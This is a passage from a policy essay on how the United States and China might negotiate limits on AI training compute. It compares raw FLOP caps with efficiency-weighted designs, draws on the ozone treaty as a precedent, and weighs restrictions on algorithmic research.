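The choice of test would change the result too. Heffernan reports that the best Chinese model was only 2.7% behind the best American one in a ranking of users' preferences in March 2026. But a joint US–UK assessment found that Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, performed far below the newest American models in cyber tasks. China's multiplier would be higher if the chosen test showed a smaller gap, so under a limit on effective compute, each government would want the tests on which its own models did worst.

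The United States might accept an unweighted FLOP count if a distilled model's total included its teacher model's compute. China denies that its developers distil American models "aggressively and maliciously", so it might see agreeing to such a rule as admitting that they do.

### How the preferences could change

China's preference for raw FLOP depends on a continuing chip shortage, and the evidence on that is mixed. AP's *Nvidia’s AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market would fall to around 8% this year. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) reports a forecast that Chinese chips would take nearly 90% of sales in China. But in shipment data from the market-research firm IDC, Nvidia still had 34% of the market in the first half of 2026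 and Huawei 28%, according to *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026).

Shares of units are also a poor guide to total computing power. Epoch AI, quoted by ServerNews, estimates that the chips Huawei makes this year will have less than 4% of the computing power of those Nvidia ships worldwide. The Institute for Progress expected China's total capacity to grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100 chips to 8.8 million in 2027, including 2.8 million that Chinese companies would rent through foreign clouds. The US Commerce Department restricted such remote access in November 2026, so the real figure may be lower. China will probably still have far fewer chips than the United States for the next few years.

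China's efficiency advantage is less secure. If American companies stopped distillation, the Chinese multiplier would fall to about 1 on the Institute's figures, and China would have little reason to prefer either unit. American developers also have far more compute for experiments, which a ceiling on individual runs would not limit. A ceiling set in raw FLOP would give them a strong reason to use that compute to find more efficient methods. If they found one four times as efficient as China's, the United States would gain from raw FLOP instead.

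Ozone negotiators changed sides in much this way. In the early and mid-1980s, the United States was the main advocate of a comprehensive treaty to cut CFCs. A few years later, most European governments were pressing for an early end to HCFCs, and the United States was more cautious. In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, Falkner traces the reversal to what each side's companies had invested in. The American firm DuPont was expanding production of HCFCs, while Britain's ICI had moved faster towards HFCs. France, whose producer Atochem had also chosen HCFCs, did not join the European campaign.

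A risk multiplier would cause a different dispute. Chinese developers publish the parameters of many of their best models, so they could not get a lower multiplier for filtering users' requests, while American companies that control access to their models would. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, by nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's systems. China could cite that attack in response. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has complained about "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A separate ceiling for biological models would probably be less divisive, since biological runs are a small part of either country's compute.

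If limits were a percentage of past use, countries would have a similar dispute over the baseline year, because each would want a year in which it used a lot of compute for training.

### What made the ozone bargain easier

A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they had a commercial reason to accept limits. DuPont, the biggest, had spent about $70 million on research into substitutes in the late 1970s. In 1986 it announced support for an international cap on the growth of emissions. After governments signed the Protocol, thirteen producers founded joint programmes to test the toxicity and environmental effects of possible replacements, while competing to sell them. By 1989 DuPont was planning commercial production of HFC-134a, a chlorine-free refrigerant, by the end of 1990. Falkner argues that these investments determined how quickly governments thought they could tighten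 the treaty.

AI chips have even fewer producers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes over 60% of AI compute to Nvidia. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reports that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with between 6 and 59 for each controlled item of nuclear technology.

But under a limit on training, these companies would have no substitute comparable to HFC-134a to sell. The nearest alternative to selling new models is to keep selling the use of existing ones, which the plan in *The Closing Window* would allow. That would preserve much of their present revenue, though not the growth that investors in new data centres are counting on.

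The harm from AI is also less clearly shared. Every country loses from a thinner ozone layer, and no government gained power by causing it, but many governments expect AI to bring military and economic strength. Bessent told CNBC in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Scher argues that building a superintelligence nobody could control would bring no advantage, because it would kill its owners along with everyone else. This argument would help an agreement only if both governments believed it, and Scher concedes that not everyone yet sees AI as dangerous.

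Access to advanced chips could serve as an inducement, as money from the Multilateral Fund did for developing countries under the ozone treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that only states with certified regulation should be able to import them. How much China would give up for them is uncertain. Bessent said Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they are allowed to buy, because China is building its own supply. But an analyst quoted by AP says demand for AI chips in China still exceeds supply.

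### Who could supply the numbers?

Both sides in the ozone negotiations could use the same scientists' figures, even though the early estimates differed widely and the assessments were never binding. An assessor for AI could also work without legal powers, but both countries would have to trust it, and it would need data on the latest training methods.

One candidate is the International AI Safety Report, which an expert group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio prepares for the international AI summits. Its second edition appeared in February 2026. The group reviews published evidence on what AI can do and how it might cause harm, but has no authority to set limits.

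Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025 to inform policy without prescribing it. The panel's preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, covers seven areas, from the state of the science to human rights (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Its first report on a single theme, AI agents, followed in the autumn. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi*, the panel urged governments to act before science could fully explain how accidents happen.

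The panel could in principle recommend a weight, but no existing agreement would use one. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments only to begin discussing a shared framework for managing AI risks (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). In a speech there, he also spoke of comparable assessments and common terminology (WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026), both of which a common unit for compute would need.

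The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, also have their own dialogue, announced after a summit in September 2026, but even its vocabulary is unsettled. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But the Chinese account of their next meeting still referred to artificial intelligence.

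In November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, and Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent reported an agreement that humans must take part in major military decisions. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Neither subject involves a limit on compute, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. They expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

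Experts who spoke to VOA expected the dialogue to produce a system for reporting serious AI incidents rather than comprehensive rules. Even that would require the two governments to agree on how serious an incident must be before one has to notify the other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

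None of these bodies can set a binding number, but the lack of measurements is a more immediate obstacle. American and Chinese testers could start by separately estimating the multipliers of a few openly published models and comparing their results. If they disagreed even where no secrets were at stake, they would be unlikely to agree about the most advanced models.

### Four designs compared

Governments have at least four options. They could lower a cap on raw compute on a fixed schedule, publish one weight for everyone, audit the weight each developer declares, or sort training methods into a few broad classes with set weights.

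| Design | Accuracy | Ease of audit | Exposure of secrets | Main disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cap on a schedule | Misses differences between developers | Easiest, since only compute counts | Low | The first cap and how fast it falls |
| One published weight | Misses the same differences but follows measured progress | As easy for each run | Low for each run, though the assessor needs recent data | Every revision |
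| Declared weights | Best in principle | Hardest | High | Every large run |
| Broad classes | Within a factor of two, in the example below | Intermediate | Shows roughly how efficient a developer is | Boundaries between classes |

A falling cap on raw compute is simpler than a weighted one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* defends FLOP as an objective measure that makes it possible to stop a dangerous training run before it starts. The paper considers adding memory speed and the bandwidth between chips as triggers, but rejects them as too complex and variable. The same objection applies to efficiency weights.

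*The Closing Window* also uses raw FLOP, but says the cap must fall once better methods make it possible to build dangerous models below it. A schedule would set those reductions in advance. Under Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty, the parties would instead meet at least once a year to review the threshold, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

However, governments might struggle to agree even on a raw cap, since Koopmanschap and Barten compare drafts whose ceilings differ by up to a thousandfold. A schedule based on the wrong rate of progress would soon be too strict or too loose, and the cap would still let B's country train stronger models than A's.

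A single published weight has the same mathematical effect as a falling cap, but a panel can base the weight on measurements instead of a forecast. If methods improved sixfold in a year when negotiators had expected threefold, the weight would rise to 6 and the cap would still correspond to the intended capability. But whoever calculates the weight in effect sets the limit. *The Closing Window* gives estimates of yearly improvement from 3-fold to 60-fold, and using the highest instead of the lowest would make the following year's allowance 20 times smaller.

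Declared and audited weights are the only design that aims to hold A's country and B's country to the same capability, which is a powerful argument for a government that mainly fears a rival's secret breakthrough. But auditors would have to examine the most valuable part of a company's work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let inspectors see the training data of monitored runs, but only with logging and other safeguards against leaks of trade secrets. Those runs are smaller than A or B, and a country would guard the methods behind its best models more closely. Auditors might also be unable to measure the gap between the two countries. In the earlier example, extrapolating from small trials put run B's multiplier anywhere between 3.2 and 7.8, so a fourfold gap would be hard to establish precisely.

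If methods were grouped into broad classes, governments would have to agree only on roughly how efficient each method is. Suppose methods with a multiplier below 2 had a weight of 1, those from 2 to 8 a weight of 4, and those from 8 to 32 a weight of 16. For a method with a multiplier from 2 to 8, the weight would be off by at most a factor of two. Run B would count as 4×10^25 FLOP, the same as A, whether its true multiplier was 3.4 or 5.

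States would then argue over the boundaries between classes. Under a ceiling of 4×10^25 weighted FLOP, a developer whose estimated multiplier rose from 7.9 to 8.1 would lose three quarters of its raw allowance. If the classes kept the same reference method and efficiency rose threefold a year, a typical developer would move up a class every 15 months. The United States and China would be disputing almost exactly the difference between a weight of 1 and a weight of 4. Broad classes would make that disagreement easier to state but might not help the two countries resolve it.

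### Limits on research as part of the bargain

All four designs become harder to enforce as methods improve. If a treaty began with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and lowered it to match progress, the ceiling would reach 10^22 FLOP in just over four years at the threefold rate, or a little over one year at the 60-fold rate. Sixteen H100 chips can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so inspectors would then have to look for clusters that small. *The Closing Window* warns that compute limits would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model.

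Scher therefore argues that a treaty must restrict both compute and research into better algorithms, because restricting only one would let progress continue. A compute cap by itself might slow research, but probably not enough to stop progress, and anyone who evaded the cap could still use existing methods.

Restrictions on research would also change who gains. A compute cap sets back the United States most because it has the most chips. A research ban would probably set back China more, relative to its other strengths, because its developers use efficiency to make up for having fewer chips. Negotiators could trade one concession for the other, and might then not need an efficiency weight.

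The exchange would be uneven, because inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can detect research. The United States could barely check China's promise, even though China could verify that the United States had given up its advantage. *The Closing Window* suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly. Relatively few people can advance the most capable models, so others might notice if a government recruited many of them for a secret programme. But governments may refuse inspectors access to classified projects, and interviews would be far less useful if AI systems did the research themselves.
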